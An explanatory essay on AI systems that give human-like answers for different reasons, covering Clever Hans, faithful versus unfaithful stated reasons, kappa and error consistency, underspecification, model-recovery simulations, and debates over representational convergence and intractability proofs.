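# When AI systems match human judgments for different reasons

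## What it means to agree with people for different reasons

An AI system can give the same answers as people while relying on different features of the question. A program that labels photographs might identify a cow by the grass behind it, while a person looks at the animal. Their labels will agree as long as the cows are standing on grass. Most scores for such systems count matching answers, so they do not measure this difference. Psychologists encountered the same problem before there were computers to test. Their standard example is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintentional cues from its questioners.

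In Berlin in 1904, a former mathematics teacher named Wilhelm von Osten was exhibiting a horse, Hans, that seemed to do arithmetic. Hans tapped a forefoot to answer addition and division problems, spell words from a letter chart and give the weekday of a date. Von Osten had taught him for four years with wooden pins, a counting frame and carrots. Strangers also got correct answers, even when von Osten was away, which was strong evidence against fraud. That September, thirteen men, including a circus manager and the director of the Berlin zoo, watched for tricks and found none.

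Pfungst (1911), in *Clever Hans*, describes the tests that settled whether the horse Hans could read and add numbers. The main method of Oskar Pfungst, of the psychological institute at Berlin's university, was to ask questions that nobody present could answer. When he showed Hans number cards that no person could see, Hans got 8% right in 49 trials, against 98% in 42 trials where the questioner knew the number. For addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 right. When the two men repeated each problem knowing the total, he got 29 of 31.

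So Hans needed somebody who knew the answer. Von Osten believed the horse's hearing was acute enough to pick up even a silent question, but Pfungst got correct answers without asking the question either aloud or in his head. He then fitted Hans with large blinders. Hans answered correctly in 6% of the 35 trials where he certainly could not see the questioner, and in 89% of the 56 where he could. Pfungst found the signal by watching von Osten. Hans started tapping when the questioner leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, and stopped when the questioner's head jerked up a little at the expected tap.

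Pfungst's most convincing test was to make the horse give answers he chose. He asked for 3 plus 4, stayed bent over until the fourteenth tap, and got 14. Twenty-six trials of this kind had the same result. He had also made the movements himself before he knew about them, and he found that nearly everyone does. In the laboratory, he played the horse's part, tapping while 25 people thought of numbers. All but two made the involuntary movements, which rarely reached a millimetre, and none of them worked out what he was looking for.

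### Operative, stated and justifying reasons

There are two true explanations for why Hans, on an ordinary day, tapped seven times for 3 plus 4. One is that seven is the sum, which justifies the answer. The other is that the questioner's head moved after the seventh tap, which is how Hans came to give that answer.

Philosophers draw a similar line for human action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) separates normative reasons, which favour an action, from motivating reasons, for which someone acts. Suppose a government taxes sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, and that favours it. But some members of the government own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks, and perhaps they back the tax because of the shares. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the case to show how a good reason for an act can differ from the agent's own.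 Now add a minister who tells reporters that the government acted for the children, and all the senses of "reason" that matter here are on the table:

- The consideration that justifies the tax is the fall in obesity.
- The *stated reason*, meaning the explanation that a person or model gives for an output, is also the fall in obesity.
- The *operative reason* is the shares. An operative reason is whatever in fact produces the output, so that changing it changes the output.

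A stated reason is *faithful* if it reports the operative reason correctly. The minister's statement is unfaithful because it misreports the reason for the decision, even though what it says about the tax is true. To test this, an investigator would take away the shares and see whether the government still passed the tax. A known weakness of this test is that if the shares and the children's health would each have been enough alone, removing only one changes nothing. The investigator has to remove both to see that they mattered.

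An operative reason need not be something the agent thinks about. A motivating reason, in the encyclopedia's sense, is something the agent sees as counting in favour of the act. A head movement can be Hans's operative reason for answering seven even if he didn't see it as favouring that answer. Likewise, someone who calls fur texture the operative reason for a model's label "cat" is making a claim about what would change the label, not about whether the model deliberates.

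A stated reason can be unfaithful without being a lie. In a much-discussed field experiment from 1977, passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but none of them mentioned position when asked for their reasons. The effect is not very dependable. *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* cites one later study that found it only when shoppers were under time pressure, and some work in real stores that found no effect of horizontal position. What the experiment tests is also disputed. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and that only the process is a proper target for introspection. Even if that is right, a sincere answer to "why did you choose this?" can miss the cause.

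People can often report accurately what drove their choices. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between homes to rent, or between films, that differed on nine attributes. The participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. On average, these reports correlated with the weights that best fitted their choices at 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and at 0.57 for films. Other people who saw only the choices were less accurate, so the choosers apparently knew something they had not inferred from their own behaviour. A person's stated reasons are therefore evidence of their actual reasons, but the quality of that evidence varies with the task.

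### Cues, shortcuts and diagnostic items

A *cue* is a property of the input that a person or system could use to reach the answer. The numeral on the card and the questioner's posture were both cues. A *shortcut* is a cue that gives correct answers on the data used for training and testing but is not what the task is meant to measure. Hans's shortcut worked at every lesson and exhibition because someone who knew the answer was always in view.

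A system can use an unfamiliar method without taking a shortcut. A pocket calculator doesn't add the way a child does on her fingers, but its method works for every sum that fits on the display. The horse Clever Hans was using a shortcut, because his method worked only when someone else did the sum.

A *diagnostic item* is an input on which two hypotheses about the operative reason predict different outputs. The hidden number card is one. If Hans reads numerals, he should do as well as before, and if he reads people, he should fail. *Off-distribution* inputs come from a different source or mixture than the inputs used in training and testing, and they are not always diagnostic. Being questioned by strangers was a real change from Hans's lessons, and observers found his success with them impressive. But strangers also jerk their heads, so both hypotheses predicted that he would succeed, and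 his success was not evidence for one over the other.

*Reliance* is how much performance on ordinary inputs depends on a cue. Researchers measure it by removing or weakening the cue, as Pfungst did with the blinders. *Cue preference* is which of two cues decides the output when they point to different answers. When the answer to a sum was 7 but Pfungst stayed bent past the seventh tap, so that his posture indicated 14, Hans followed the posture. The two tests gave the same result for Hans, but they don't always agree. A system might follow texture whenever texture and shape conflict, yet do almost as well without texture because it can use shape instead.

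### Measuring agreement

*Agreement* is the degree to which a model's outputs match human outputs on the same items. The simplest measure is the match rate, the share of items on which the two match. An abuse filter that flags nothing can have the same match rate as one that catches half the abuse. Suppose moderators read 100 comments and flag 10 as abusive. A filter that never flags anything matches them on 90. A filter that flags 5 of those 10 comments and 5 others also matches them on 90, because it agrees with the moderators on the 5 comments they both flag and the 85 they both leave alone.

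Cohen's kappa corrects for matches that would occur by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the match rate, and p_e is the match rate expected if each side flagged at its own rate, independently of the other. For the filter that never flags, p_e is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.90, so κ is 0. For the second filter, p_e is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so κ is 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44.

Kappa loses information too. In its basic form, it counts a one-point disagreement on a five-point scale the same as a four-point one. It also depends on how common each answer is, so comparing kappas across datasets is risky. If both sides had flagged 50 comments out of 100, the same 90% match rate would give a kappa of 0.80.

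Researchers often correlate a model's ratings with the average human ratings, but correlation ignores differences in level and range. Suppose people and a model rate the wrongness of five acts on a scale from 1 to 7. The average human ratings are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and the model's are 5, 5.25, 5.5, 5.75 and 6. The correlation is a perfect 1.0, because the model's ratings rise in a straight line with the human ones. But if a rating above 4 counts as "wrong", people judge two of the acts wrong and the model judges all five wrong. Their verdicts match on 40% of the acts, and kappa is 0.

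Averaging throws away something else, which is how far people differ among themselves. An act that everyone rates 4 has the same average as one that half the people rate 1 and the other half 7. A model that answers 4 to both looks right twice, although nobody gave that answer to the second act. (None of these three measures asks whether a model and a person go wrong on the same items; error consistency, which vision researchers use, does.)

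People do not agree with one another perfectly, so a model's raw agreement score needs a standard of comparison. The usual one is the *human ceiling*, the rate at which people agree with one another, but a model can exceed it. Suppose that on questions with two options, each person independently gives the usual answer 80% of the time. Two people then match on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of items. A model that always gives the usual answer matches each person on 80% of items, because it has none of their individual variation. A model that reaches or passes the ceiling gives typical answers, but its score doesn't show how it arrived at them.

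### Same eclipses, different solar systems

*Dimensions of Disagreement* (Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) uses Galileo and Pope Urban VIII to illustrate how people can give similar answers for different reasons. Galileo put the Sun at the centre of the universe and the pope put the Earth there. Yet they would give nearly the same probability of a solar eclipse on a certain date, because the early models of both kinds made very similar predictions about what an observer on Earth would see. Someone who tested the two men only on eclipses would wrongly conclude that they agreed about the solar system.

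Oktar and colleagues call the distance between two judgments "divergence". For Galileo and Urban, the divergence on a claim S can be written |P_G(S) − P_U(S)|, the difference between the probabilities they assign to S. It is close to zero if S predicts an eclipse and large if S is "the Sun is at the centre". They use "misalignment" for a difference in how two agents represent the subject. Researchers usually estimate misalignment by asking each agent how similar many pairs of items are and correlating the two sets of answers. This takes many more questions than measuring divergence, and it covers only the parts of a representation that the researchers ask about. Two people may have the same picture of how scientists develop vaccines and still disagree about mandates because only one of them trusts academic research.

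Collecting more of the same data would not have settled the dispute. The stars look the same size all year round, which geocentrists took to show that the Earth stays at a constant distance from them, and heliocentrists that they are too far away for the Earth's motion to make a visible difference. The phases of Venus were more useful, because Venus can never look nearly full in Ptolemy's Earth-centred scheme but must at times in Copernicus's. But a diagnostic item can decide only between the hypotheses that someone has thought to compare, and this one separated only those two theories. Tycho Brahe's compromise, in which the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles a motionless Earth, predicts the same phases as Copernicus's theory.

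### Systems that learn from human judgments

Developers use human judgments both to train many AI systems and to evaluate them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs, and developers train the model to produce the kind of output that people rate highly. Oktar and colleagues point out that reducing divergence from human judgments in this way is not the same as aligning the model's representations with people's, though they accept that it may align some of them. They worry that a model trained not to depart from human judgments will also stop producing the departures that could have revealed a difference in representations. Their argument is based on what the training rewards, and how often this happens is an empirical question.

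Evaluation has a related weakness. If the test items come from the same source as the training items, a shortcut that worked in training will probably work in the test. Any finite set of matching answers is also compatible with more than one reason for giving them. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, reach a similar view about treating large pretrained models as theories of the human mind. A model can fit human data well overall but fail on the few contrasts that the original experiment was designed around. They ask for tasks on which rival theories predict different results, and for comparisons across several models.

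Shah and colleagues want to explain human thinking, but someone who only wants correct answers can reasonably accept a system that reaches them differently. If the cue is always present and reliable, it may never matter that the system uses it. Hans would have passed any examination with von Osten standing beside him. But the cue is missing when nobody present knows the answer, and people often most want a machine's help with questions of that kind.

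## Why matching answers cannot settle which reasons are at work

Suppose a clerk and a computer program at a parcel depot both decide which parcels are fragile. The clerk reads the description of the contents. The program looks for a red sticker, because nearly all the fragile parcels it learned from had one. The sticker matches the contents for 98% of parcels, so the clerk and the program agree on 98% of them, even though they use different cues. At a second depot, a packing firm puts red stickers on half the parcels at random, so the sticker matches the contents only half the time. Agreement falls to 50%, although the clerk and the program each decide the same way as before.

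Scoring more parcels at the first depot would only have made the 98% estimate more precise. Someone could work out what the program was doing by examining the 20 parcels per 1,000 with a misleading sticker, but people who see only the score have little reason to look. If two clerks agree with each other on 97% of parcels, the program already agrees with the clerks more often than they agree with each other, and its remaining mismatches look like ordinary carelessness. If the first depot had never misplaced a sticker, none of its parcels would have shown whether the program was relying on the stickers.

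### How far disagreement can grow

There is a limit to how much worse things can get at a new depot, and it doesn't depend on anybody's reasons. Let p(x) be the probability of input x in the old data and q(x) its probability in the new data. Suppose that no input is more than C times as likely in the new data as in the old, so that q(x) ≤ C·p(x) for every x. Let D be the set of inputs on which the person and the model give different answers. The rate of disagreement in the new data is then

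Σ q(x) ≤ Σ C·p(x) = C × (rate of disagreement in the old data),

where both sums run over the inputs in D. If the two disagreed on 2% of the old data and C is 10, they disagree on at most 20% of the new data.

The parcel example shows that disagreement can rise all the way to this limit. Misleading stickers went from 2% of parcels to 50%, and disagreement rose by the same factor of 25. Often it will rise much less. If the second depot had handled ten times as many parcels from one town, with the stickers as accurate as before, C would be 10 and disagreement would still be 2%. If disagreement starts at 2%, the limit is uninformative once C reaches 50, because it is then 100%.

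For an input that never occurred in the old data, p(x) is zero, so no value of C is large enough. The person and the model could disagree on every such input. If these inputs make up 5% of the new data, and every other input is at most three times as common as before, the person and the model disagree on at most 5% + 3 × 2% = 11% of the new data.

This result is hard to use because nobody knows C for photographs or sentences. Almost every one is unique, so an investigator has to sort them into kinds and compare how common each kind is. An investigator who sorted the parcels by weight and destination might find the same proportions at both depots and conclude that C is close to 1, missing the change in the stickers. To choose the right kinds, she would already have to know which cues the program uses, which is what she is trying to find out.

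### Equal scores from different models

The parcel program went by stickers because the example required it, but real training often leaves more than one solution possible. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "underspecification" for cases where the same training procedure can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training source. The data and the procedure don't determine which of these models the developer will get.

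In one study, researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. The copies had the same design and the same training images, from a large collection of labelled photographs called ImageNet. They differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes a network's random starting values and other chance events in training. On ordinary ImageNet test images they were almost equally accurate, at 75.9% with a spread of about 0.11 percentage points. Their accuracies varied much more on pixelated images. So a developer who picked one of the 50 by its ordinary test score would have left its ability to handle pixelation mostly to chance.

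The copies also differed on individual images despite their equal accuracy. Two copies typically gave different labels to 16% of the ordinary test images and to 51% of the images in ObjectNet, which shows household objects at odd angles and in unusual places. Part of that increase is probably because ObjectNet is harder, since models that are often wrong have more ways to differ. The disagreements also don't show which cues each copy used, because two networks could weigh the same cues almost identically and still label borderline images differently. The pixelation result is harder to explain this way, because the copies differed in how well they handled the loss of the same kind of information.

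The statistician Leo Breiman described this problem in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001). He pointed out that there are about 140,000 ways to choose five of 30 candidate variables for a regression. Many of the resulting models may predict almost equally well, yet each would lead an analyst to a different view of which variables matter. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events.

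### Trying to recover the model behind the answers

Researchers who study how people see often compare many trained networks to find which one best predicts human answers. With enough answers, the best predictor might also be the network most like a person. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested this idea with the THINGS odd-one-out dataset, which contains 4.7 million human choices. For each choice, a person saw three photographs from a set of 1,854 photographs of objects and picked the odd one out.

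A vision network turns each photograph into a long list of numbers, and researchers need some rule for converting those lists into choices. Avitan and Golan put one list in each row of a matrix X, multiplied it by a matrix of adjustable weights W, and computed the similarity of every pair of photographs:

S = (XW)(XW)ᵀ

The rule gives each of the three photographs a probability of being the odd one out, which is higher the more alike the other two are. The predicted odd one out is therefore the photograph that isn't in the most similar pair. If W leaves the numbers as they are, the predictions depend on how similar the photographs are in the network's original features. Researchers can instead fit W to human choices, a method called linear probing, which can stretch, shrink and mix those features to improve the predictions.

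Avitan and Golan fitted 20 networks that varied in design and training to 4.5 million human choices. Several came close to the human ceiling, and no network was significantly better than all the others. They therefore couldn't have told from the human data alone which network was most like a person.

Avitan and Golan then built datasets for which they knew the right answer. They treated one fitted network as the human population and drew artificial choices from its probabilities. They adjusted the randomness of these choices to match that of real people, who agree with the majority of other participants on 67.8% of trials. They then fitted all 20 networks afresh to the artificial choices, including the network that had produced them, and checked which best predicted further choices about photographs left out of the fitting. If the method works, the network that produced the data should predict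 best. They ran 600 of these simulations at each of 18 dataset sizes, using every network as the source 30 times per size.

With a few thousand training trials, the true source won less than 20% of the time. With 100,000, which is more than most laboratories collect, it won less than half the time. Accuracy then leveled off, and even with 4.2 million trials the true source won in fewer than 80% of simulations. Picking a network at random would be right 5% of the time, so the method is informative. But the simulations were easier than any real study, because the true source was always one of the 20 candidate networks, and the process in a human head would not be.

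The mistakes also favoured one network, a version of OpenAI's CLIP (which learned from images paired with text), which repeatedly won on data that other networks had produced. Four of the 20 networks had an average rank worse than second on their own data. Asking an easier question didn't help much. In a larger set of 30 networks, Avitan and Golan checked only whether the winner had the same type of training as the source: labelled images, unlabelled images, or images with text. The method got this right 73.7% of the time, and it identified which of two broad designs the source had 70.3% of the time.

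### Why flexible fitting hides the source

The fitting can erase a real difference between networks. Suppose one network represents objects mainly by size and only faintly by colour, and another does the reverse. Both are shown a large red ball, a large blue ball and a small red ball. The first network would choose the small ball as the odd one out, and the second would choose the blue one. If both are then fitted to a person who goes by colour, the weights in W turn up the faint colour signal in the first network and turn down its strong size signal, so both networks choose the blue ball. The networks differed in how much weight they gave to size and colour, and the fitting has replaced those weights with the person's.

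This explains how two networks can tie, but not why a network would lose on data it produced itself. Avitan and Golan first looked at the number of adjustable weights, since a network with more features gets a bigger W. Cutting every network down to 500 features didn't improve recovery. Recovery depended more on how much the original fit to human choices had changed a network's pattern of similarities. Networks that had needed a large change were more likely to lose to rivals on their own data. A plausible reason is that each new fit starts from the network's original similarities, and the fitting procedure penalises large departures from them. A rival whose similarities were already close to human ones needs a smaller change, so it is penalised less. Networks whose adjusted features varied along many independent directions were also harder to recover, perhaps because more directions take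 more data to estimate.

Avitan and Golan could make the sources easier to identify by allowing less adjustment, but then the networks predicted human choices much less well. Some adjustment is reasonable because even a network that worked roughly as people do might weight its features somewhat differently, and people also differ from one another. So researchers can't fix the problem just by banning adjustment, and a high score after adjustment is weak evidence that a network had human-like similarities before it. The exact percentages are specific to these networks and this task, so we can't infer from them how badly the same method does with brain recordings. Avitan and Golan suggest choosing photographs on which the candidate networks disagree, which is the same remedy as looking for misleading stickers.

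### Whether hard tasks leave fewer solutions

The parcel program had one easy task, and a sticker was enough to do it. Harder tasks may be different. In the second part of *Explanatory Models in Neuroscience* (2024), Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins argue that the harder a task is, the fewer workable ways there are to do it, so two systems that can both do it are more likely to resemble each other. They call this the contravariance principle. For example, many tricks will produce the answer 7 for 3 + 4, but far fewer methods will give the correct sum for any two numbers of any length.

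Any system that can do ten tasks can also do the first nine, so adding a task can never enlarge the set of solutions. The AI researcher Andrew Lampinen adds in *What cognitive science can learn from AI* that the best solution to many tasks together can be quite unlike the best solution to each one separately. If that is right, experiments with toy problems may exaggerate how often machines and people solve problems differently, because toy problems permit solutions that would fail in a richer world.

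People's answers can also depend on how richly a task is presented. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (Carvalho and Lampinen, 2025) describes an experiment in which people judged a trolley problem (a dilemma about whether to sacrifice one person to save several) very differently in virtual reality than in a written version. A model that matched the written judgments would not have matched the ones made in virtual reality.

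But a new task helps only if it rules out a possible strategy. Ten more depots with equally reliable stickers would not rule out the sticker program, but a single depot with random stickers would. The new data must break the link between the cues, and even a large, varied dataset can contain links that hold throughout. Even if only one strategy works on every training task, it may not be the one that people use, since it could be a general ability to work out what earns reward.

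The boldest version of the argument is *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), by Huh, Cheung and colleagues. They propose that as networks get larger and learn more tasks, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of the world, even when one network learns from images and another from text. To test this, they took captioned pictures and found each picture's nearest neighbours in a vision model's representations and each caption's nearest neighbours in a language model's. They then measured how much the two sets overlapped. Better language models overlapped more with vision models, but the highest score was about 0.16, where 1 is complete overlap. Huh and colleagues left open whether that counts as strong or weak agreement.

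Later tests have given the idea some support but also narrowed it. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, learned to translate between different models' text representations without seeing the same text represented by both, which would be very hard if the representations had no common structure. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that network size alone can raise similarity scores. When they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, although different models still tended to represent the same items as close neighbours. Avitan and Golan's simulations also offer modest evidence that the training method leaves a trace, because otherwise they could not have identified the method as often as they did.

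If the convergence is real and goes further than anyone has yet measured, it would show that a certain kind of learner, given a certain kind of data, tends to reach the same solution. A cue found in one model would then be a good guess for the others. Extending the conclusion to people requires assuming that they solve the same problem under similar constraints, but people learn with bodies, from far less text, and not from a collection of captioned photographs. Twenty programs trained at the first depot might all rely on the sticker and so agree closely with one another, but their agreement would not be evidence of how the clerk decides.

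Shared representations would not show which reason is behind a model's answer either, just as they did not settle the disagreement about vaccine mandates in the example from Oktar and colleagues. A model might represent both a parcel's contents and its sticker, as a person does, but base its answer on the sticker.

### The claim that human behaviour is too hard to learn

Some critics of AI think they can rule out convergence on human cognition. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*, say they have proved that building systems with human-like or human-level cognition is computationally intractable, which means roughly that the time or other resources required grow so fast with the size of the problem that nobody could supply them. They conclude that any AI system built in the near future is at best a "decoy". If the proof worked,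 it would give a mathematical reason to expect every impressive match with human answers to fail in some cases.

The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution of situations and human behaviours. Her task is to find a program A, no longer than some fixed length, such that

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation of size n, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours that would be human-like in s. A behaviour picked at random from B would be human-like with probability |B_s|/|B|. The program only has to beat random guessing by a margin ε(n), which may shrink as n grows, but not too quickly, and it only has to do so with some modest probability. This requirement is very weak, so a proof that no efficient method can meet it would be a strong result.

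Van Rooij and colleagues base their argument on Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem that computer scientists already know to be intractable. The input is strings of bits, each labelled 0 or 1, with a guarantee that either some efficient short program predicts the labels perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin flip. The task is to determine which is true. Suppose Dr. Ingenia had an efficient learning method. She could run it on the labelled strings and test the resulting program on fresh ones. If the program did noticeably better than chance, the labels would have to be predictable. If it didn't, no short program could predict them noticeably better than chance. She would have solved an intractable problem efficiently, so her method cannot exist.

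Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found the gap in this argument. Dr. Ingenia's method only had to learn from human behaviour, but the argument runs it on arbitrary strings of bits. A method could be excellent at learning from human behaviour and still be useless on those strings. In the appendix to their paper, van Rooij and colleagues do assume a method that works for any distribution, and the reasoning is valid under that assumption. But then it shows only that no efficient method can learn every function that an efficient program could compute, which theorists have accepted for decades.

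Guerzhoy also shows that the original proof implies that some learnable tasks are intractable. Every step still holds if "the labels of ImageNet photographs" replaces "human behaviour" throughout, yet networks learned to label those photographs years ago. The proof also holds for the task of telling whether an image's average brightness is above or below the midpoint, which is trivially easy to learn. Since the proof would make even this task intractable, it can't establish anything about human behaviour in particular.

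One way to try to repair the proof is to argue that human behaviour is so varied that it is nearly arbitrary. Guerzhoy replies that it is full of structure (a chess player's moves obey the rules of chess, for example) and that nobody has shown the structure to be too weak to help. A learning method may also have built-in tendencies that suit the structure, as image networks do for natural images. A more promising argument is that people can carry out algorithms whose results are practically impossible to learn from examples, such as the scrambling functions used in cryptography. But people mostly do this with pen and paper, and if the training data include the intermediate steps, learning may become much easier. The data may also include a computer program for the same algorithm. The published proof leaves open whether human behaviour can be learned, and Guerzhoy acknowledges that these replies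 don't prove it can.

A second paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026), adds an argument from the fact that people exist. If physical processes on Earth produced creatures with human language, and producing them is intractable, then either something absurdly unlikely happened or the usual assumptions about which problems are intractable are false. This counts against the broad claim that nobody can create human-level systems. It has less force against the narrower claim about learning from examples of human behaviour, because evolution did not produce people that way.

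The dispute matters for claims about present-day models because other researchers have built on the proof. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, cite it as showing that there must be inputs on which language models fail to respond as people do. Because of the gap Guerzhoy found, the proof can't establish that such inputs must exist. Even a repaired proof would not identify those inputs or show that models fail on them because their reasons differ from people's. A model could rely on the same cues as people but perform worse because it uses them less accurately.

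Schröder and colleagues also make an argument that doesn't need the proof. Language models learn from sequences of words and word fragments, so we should expect their human-like answers to carry over to text that looks similar, but not necessarily to text that means something similar. Experimenters can test this prediction about where agreement will fail by changing a few words in a familiar question so that its meaning changes a great deal. The new question may never have occurred in the old data, even if it looks familiar, and a high rate of past agreement doesn't guarantee agreement on such questions.

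## Comparing errors and similarity judgments in vision

In the parcel depot example, only the 20 parcels per 1,000 with a misleading sticker could have shown that the program relied on stickers. Researchers can look for the same kind of evidence in vision models, without altering any images, by comparing which pictures models and people get wrong or which objects they treat as alike. If a network and a person use the same cues, they should tend to make errors on the same pictures.

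### Error consistency

*Error consistency* measures how much two observers' errors fall on the same images, beyond the overlap their accuracies would produce by chance. Researchers mark each answer right or wrong, count the images on which both observers are right or both are wrong, and apply Cohen's kappa to that count.

Suppose a person and a network each label 100 photographs, and each gets 90 right. If their errors were independent, they would both be right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the photographs and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so chance agreement is 82%. If they actually agree on 86%, then

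κ = (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.04 / 0.18 ≈ 0.22

In this case the two observers each make 10 errors and share 3 of them, where chance would give 1. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) prove in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that when two observers are equally accurate, kappa is the share of results that one would have to copy from the other, with the rest independent, to produce the observed agreement. Here that share would be 22%.

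The measure does not distinguish between different wrong answers. If a person labels a photograph of a cat "dog" and the network labels it "truck", that counts as agreement.

Two observers can make the same errors without using the same cues, because some images are hard for everyone. Suppose 20 of the 100 photographs are so dark that any observer gets only half of them right, and the other 80 are so clear that nobody misses one. Two observers with completely different methods would each score 90%. On the dark photographs, they would typically both be right on 5 and both wrong on 5, so they would agree on 90% of the full set. Kappa would be 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44, only because some of the photographs were dark.

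Low consistency doesn't necessarily mean different methods, either. If two people use identical methods and their only errors come from accidentally selecting the wrong answer, their kappa will be about 0. Researchers therefore compare a model's score with the human ceiling, here the average kappa between pairs of people, rather than with 1.

### The first comparisons with people

The psychologist David Green argued in the 1960s that a theory of perception should predict responses to individual stimuli as well as average responses. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, applied this idea to neural networks and introduced error consistency as the measure. They used data from people who saw each picture for a fifth of a second and then chose one of 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair. They gave the same pictures to 16 convolutional networks, the standard image classifiers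 of the time. The pictures included ordinary photographs, line drawings, silhouettes, and images that combined one object's shape with another's texture.

On the images with conflicting shape and texture, the average kappa was 0.331 between people and 0.068 between people and the classifier ResNet-50. CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the primate visual system, had the best results on a leading benchmark of similarity to the brain, but its kappa with people was 0.066. Its kappa with ResNet-50 was 0.711. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy were more consistent with people on silhouettes, no more consistent on line drawings or the conflicting images, and less consistent on ordinary photographs. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and these networks were very likely using different strategies.

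Later work has weakened some of these results. One problem is that kappa can't be high when two observers differ a lot in accuracy. Suppose a person gets 90% of the pictures right and a network gets 50%, so they would agree on 50% by chance. Even if the network misses every picture that the person misses, they agree on only 60%, so kappa is at most 0.2. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, re-examined the data on line drawings and found that differences in accuracy explained at least part of the low consistency between people and networks.

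They also attribute the networks' apparent similarity to how their outputs were converted into categories. The networks had learned 1,000 ImageNet labels, which the original researchers combined into 16 categories by averaging probabilities. On line drawings, this conversion strongly biased the answers towards some categories. Two networks that both answer "clock" too often will be right about the same clocks and wrong about many of the same other objects, whatever cues they use. When Qian and colleagues replaced the conversion with a classifier fitted to the 16 categories, the unusual similarity among networks largely disappeared.

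The estimates are also noisy. Klein and colleagues reanalysed a 2021 study, also led by Geirhos, that compared 52 models with people on 17 kinds of altered images. They repeatedly resampled the original trials and recalculated every score. People were still more consistent with one another than the models were with people. But every model's 95% confidence interval overlapped those of its neighbours in the ranking, so the data can't support most claims that one model makes more human-like errors than another. In simulations with 400 images, the interval was about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the gap between people and machines in the 2021 study. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 images per observer, at a difficulty where observers get about 75% right. At 95% accuracy, 1,000 images would yield only 50 errors to compare.

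### Silhouettes and Gestalt grouping

In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested much newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on Gestalt grouping, the way human vision organises parts into wholes. They gave 45 models four tasks: picking the odd colour out of three chart marks, counting the differently coloured series in a scatterplot, picking the odd object out of three photographs, and naming an object from its black silhouette. Fifteen of the models were vision networks that don't produce written answers, so the researchers derived answers from the networks' representations.

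All the human data came from earlier studies. Only the silhouettes had both a correct label and individual human answers for each image, so only this task allowed a comparison of accuracy with error consistency. Those answers came from the ten people whose silhouette data Geirhos and colleagues had used.

The ten people averaged 72% correct on the 80 test silhouettes, and 34 of the 45 models did better. Only Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-Pro and GPT-5.5 reached the human ceiling for error consistency, which was 0.489. Across all 45 models, the rank correlation between accuracy and error consistency was 0.38, so a model's accuracy was a poor predictor of whether it made errors on the same silhouettes as people. The table compares the human average with four of the models. SigLIP is a vision network trained, like CLIP, on images paired with text.

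| Observer | Correct | Error consistency with people | Matches people's most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 72% | 0.489 | – |
| SigLIP | 84% | 0.365 | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83% | 0.319 | 71% |
| CLIP | 75% | 0.453 | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 0.589 | 81% |

A model as accurate as SigLIP could have a kappa of up to about 0.66 with a person of average accuracy, so SigLIP's high accuracy does not fully explain its low consistency.

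The last column shows how often each model gave people's most common answer, which kappa doesn't measure. Claude Opus 4.6 named 62 silhouettes correctly but gave the most common human answer on 65, so on at least three silhouettes it gave the same wrong answer that people most often gave, out of 15 possible wrong answers. SigLIP named 67 correctly and gave the most common human answer on 60, so it was right on at least seven silhouettes where that answer was wrong. Matching a specific mistake is better evidence of similar processing than failing on the same image. Still, three silhouettes is very few, and any system that relies on outlines could mistake a bear for a dog if the bear's outline looks like a dog's.

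Athreya and Malladi show that their version of kappa can be written as

κ = 2 Cov(m, p) / (1 − c)

where m is 1 if the model is right about an image and 0 if it is wrong, p is the fraction of people who are right about it, and c is chance agreement. The covariance is high when the model tends to succeed on the images that most people get right. In other words, kappa measures whether a model finds the same silhouettes hard as people do, which leaves open the possibility that some silhouettes are just hard.

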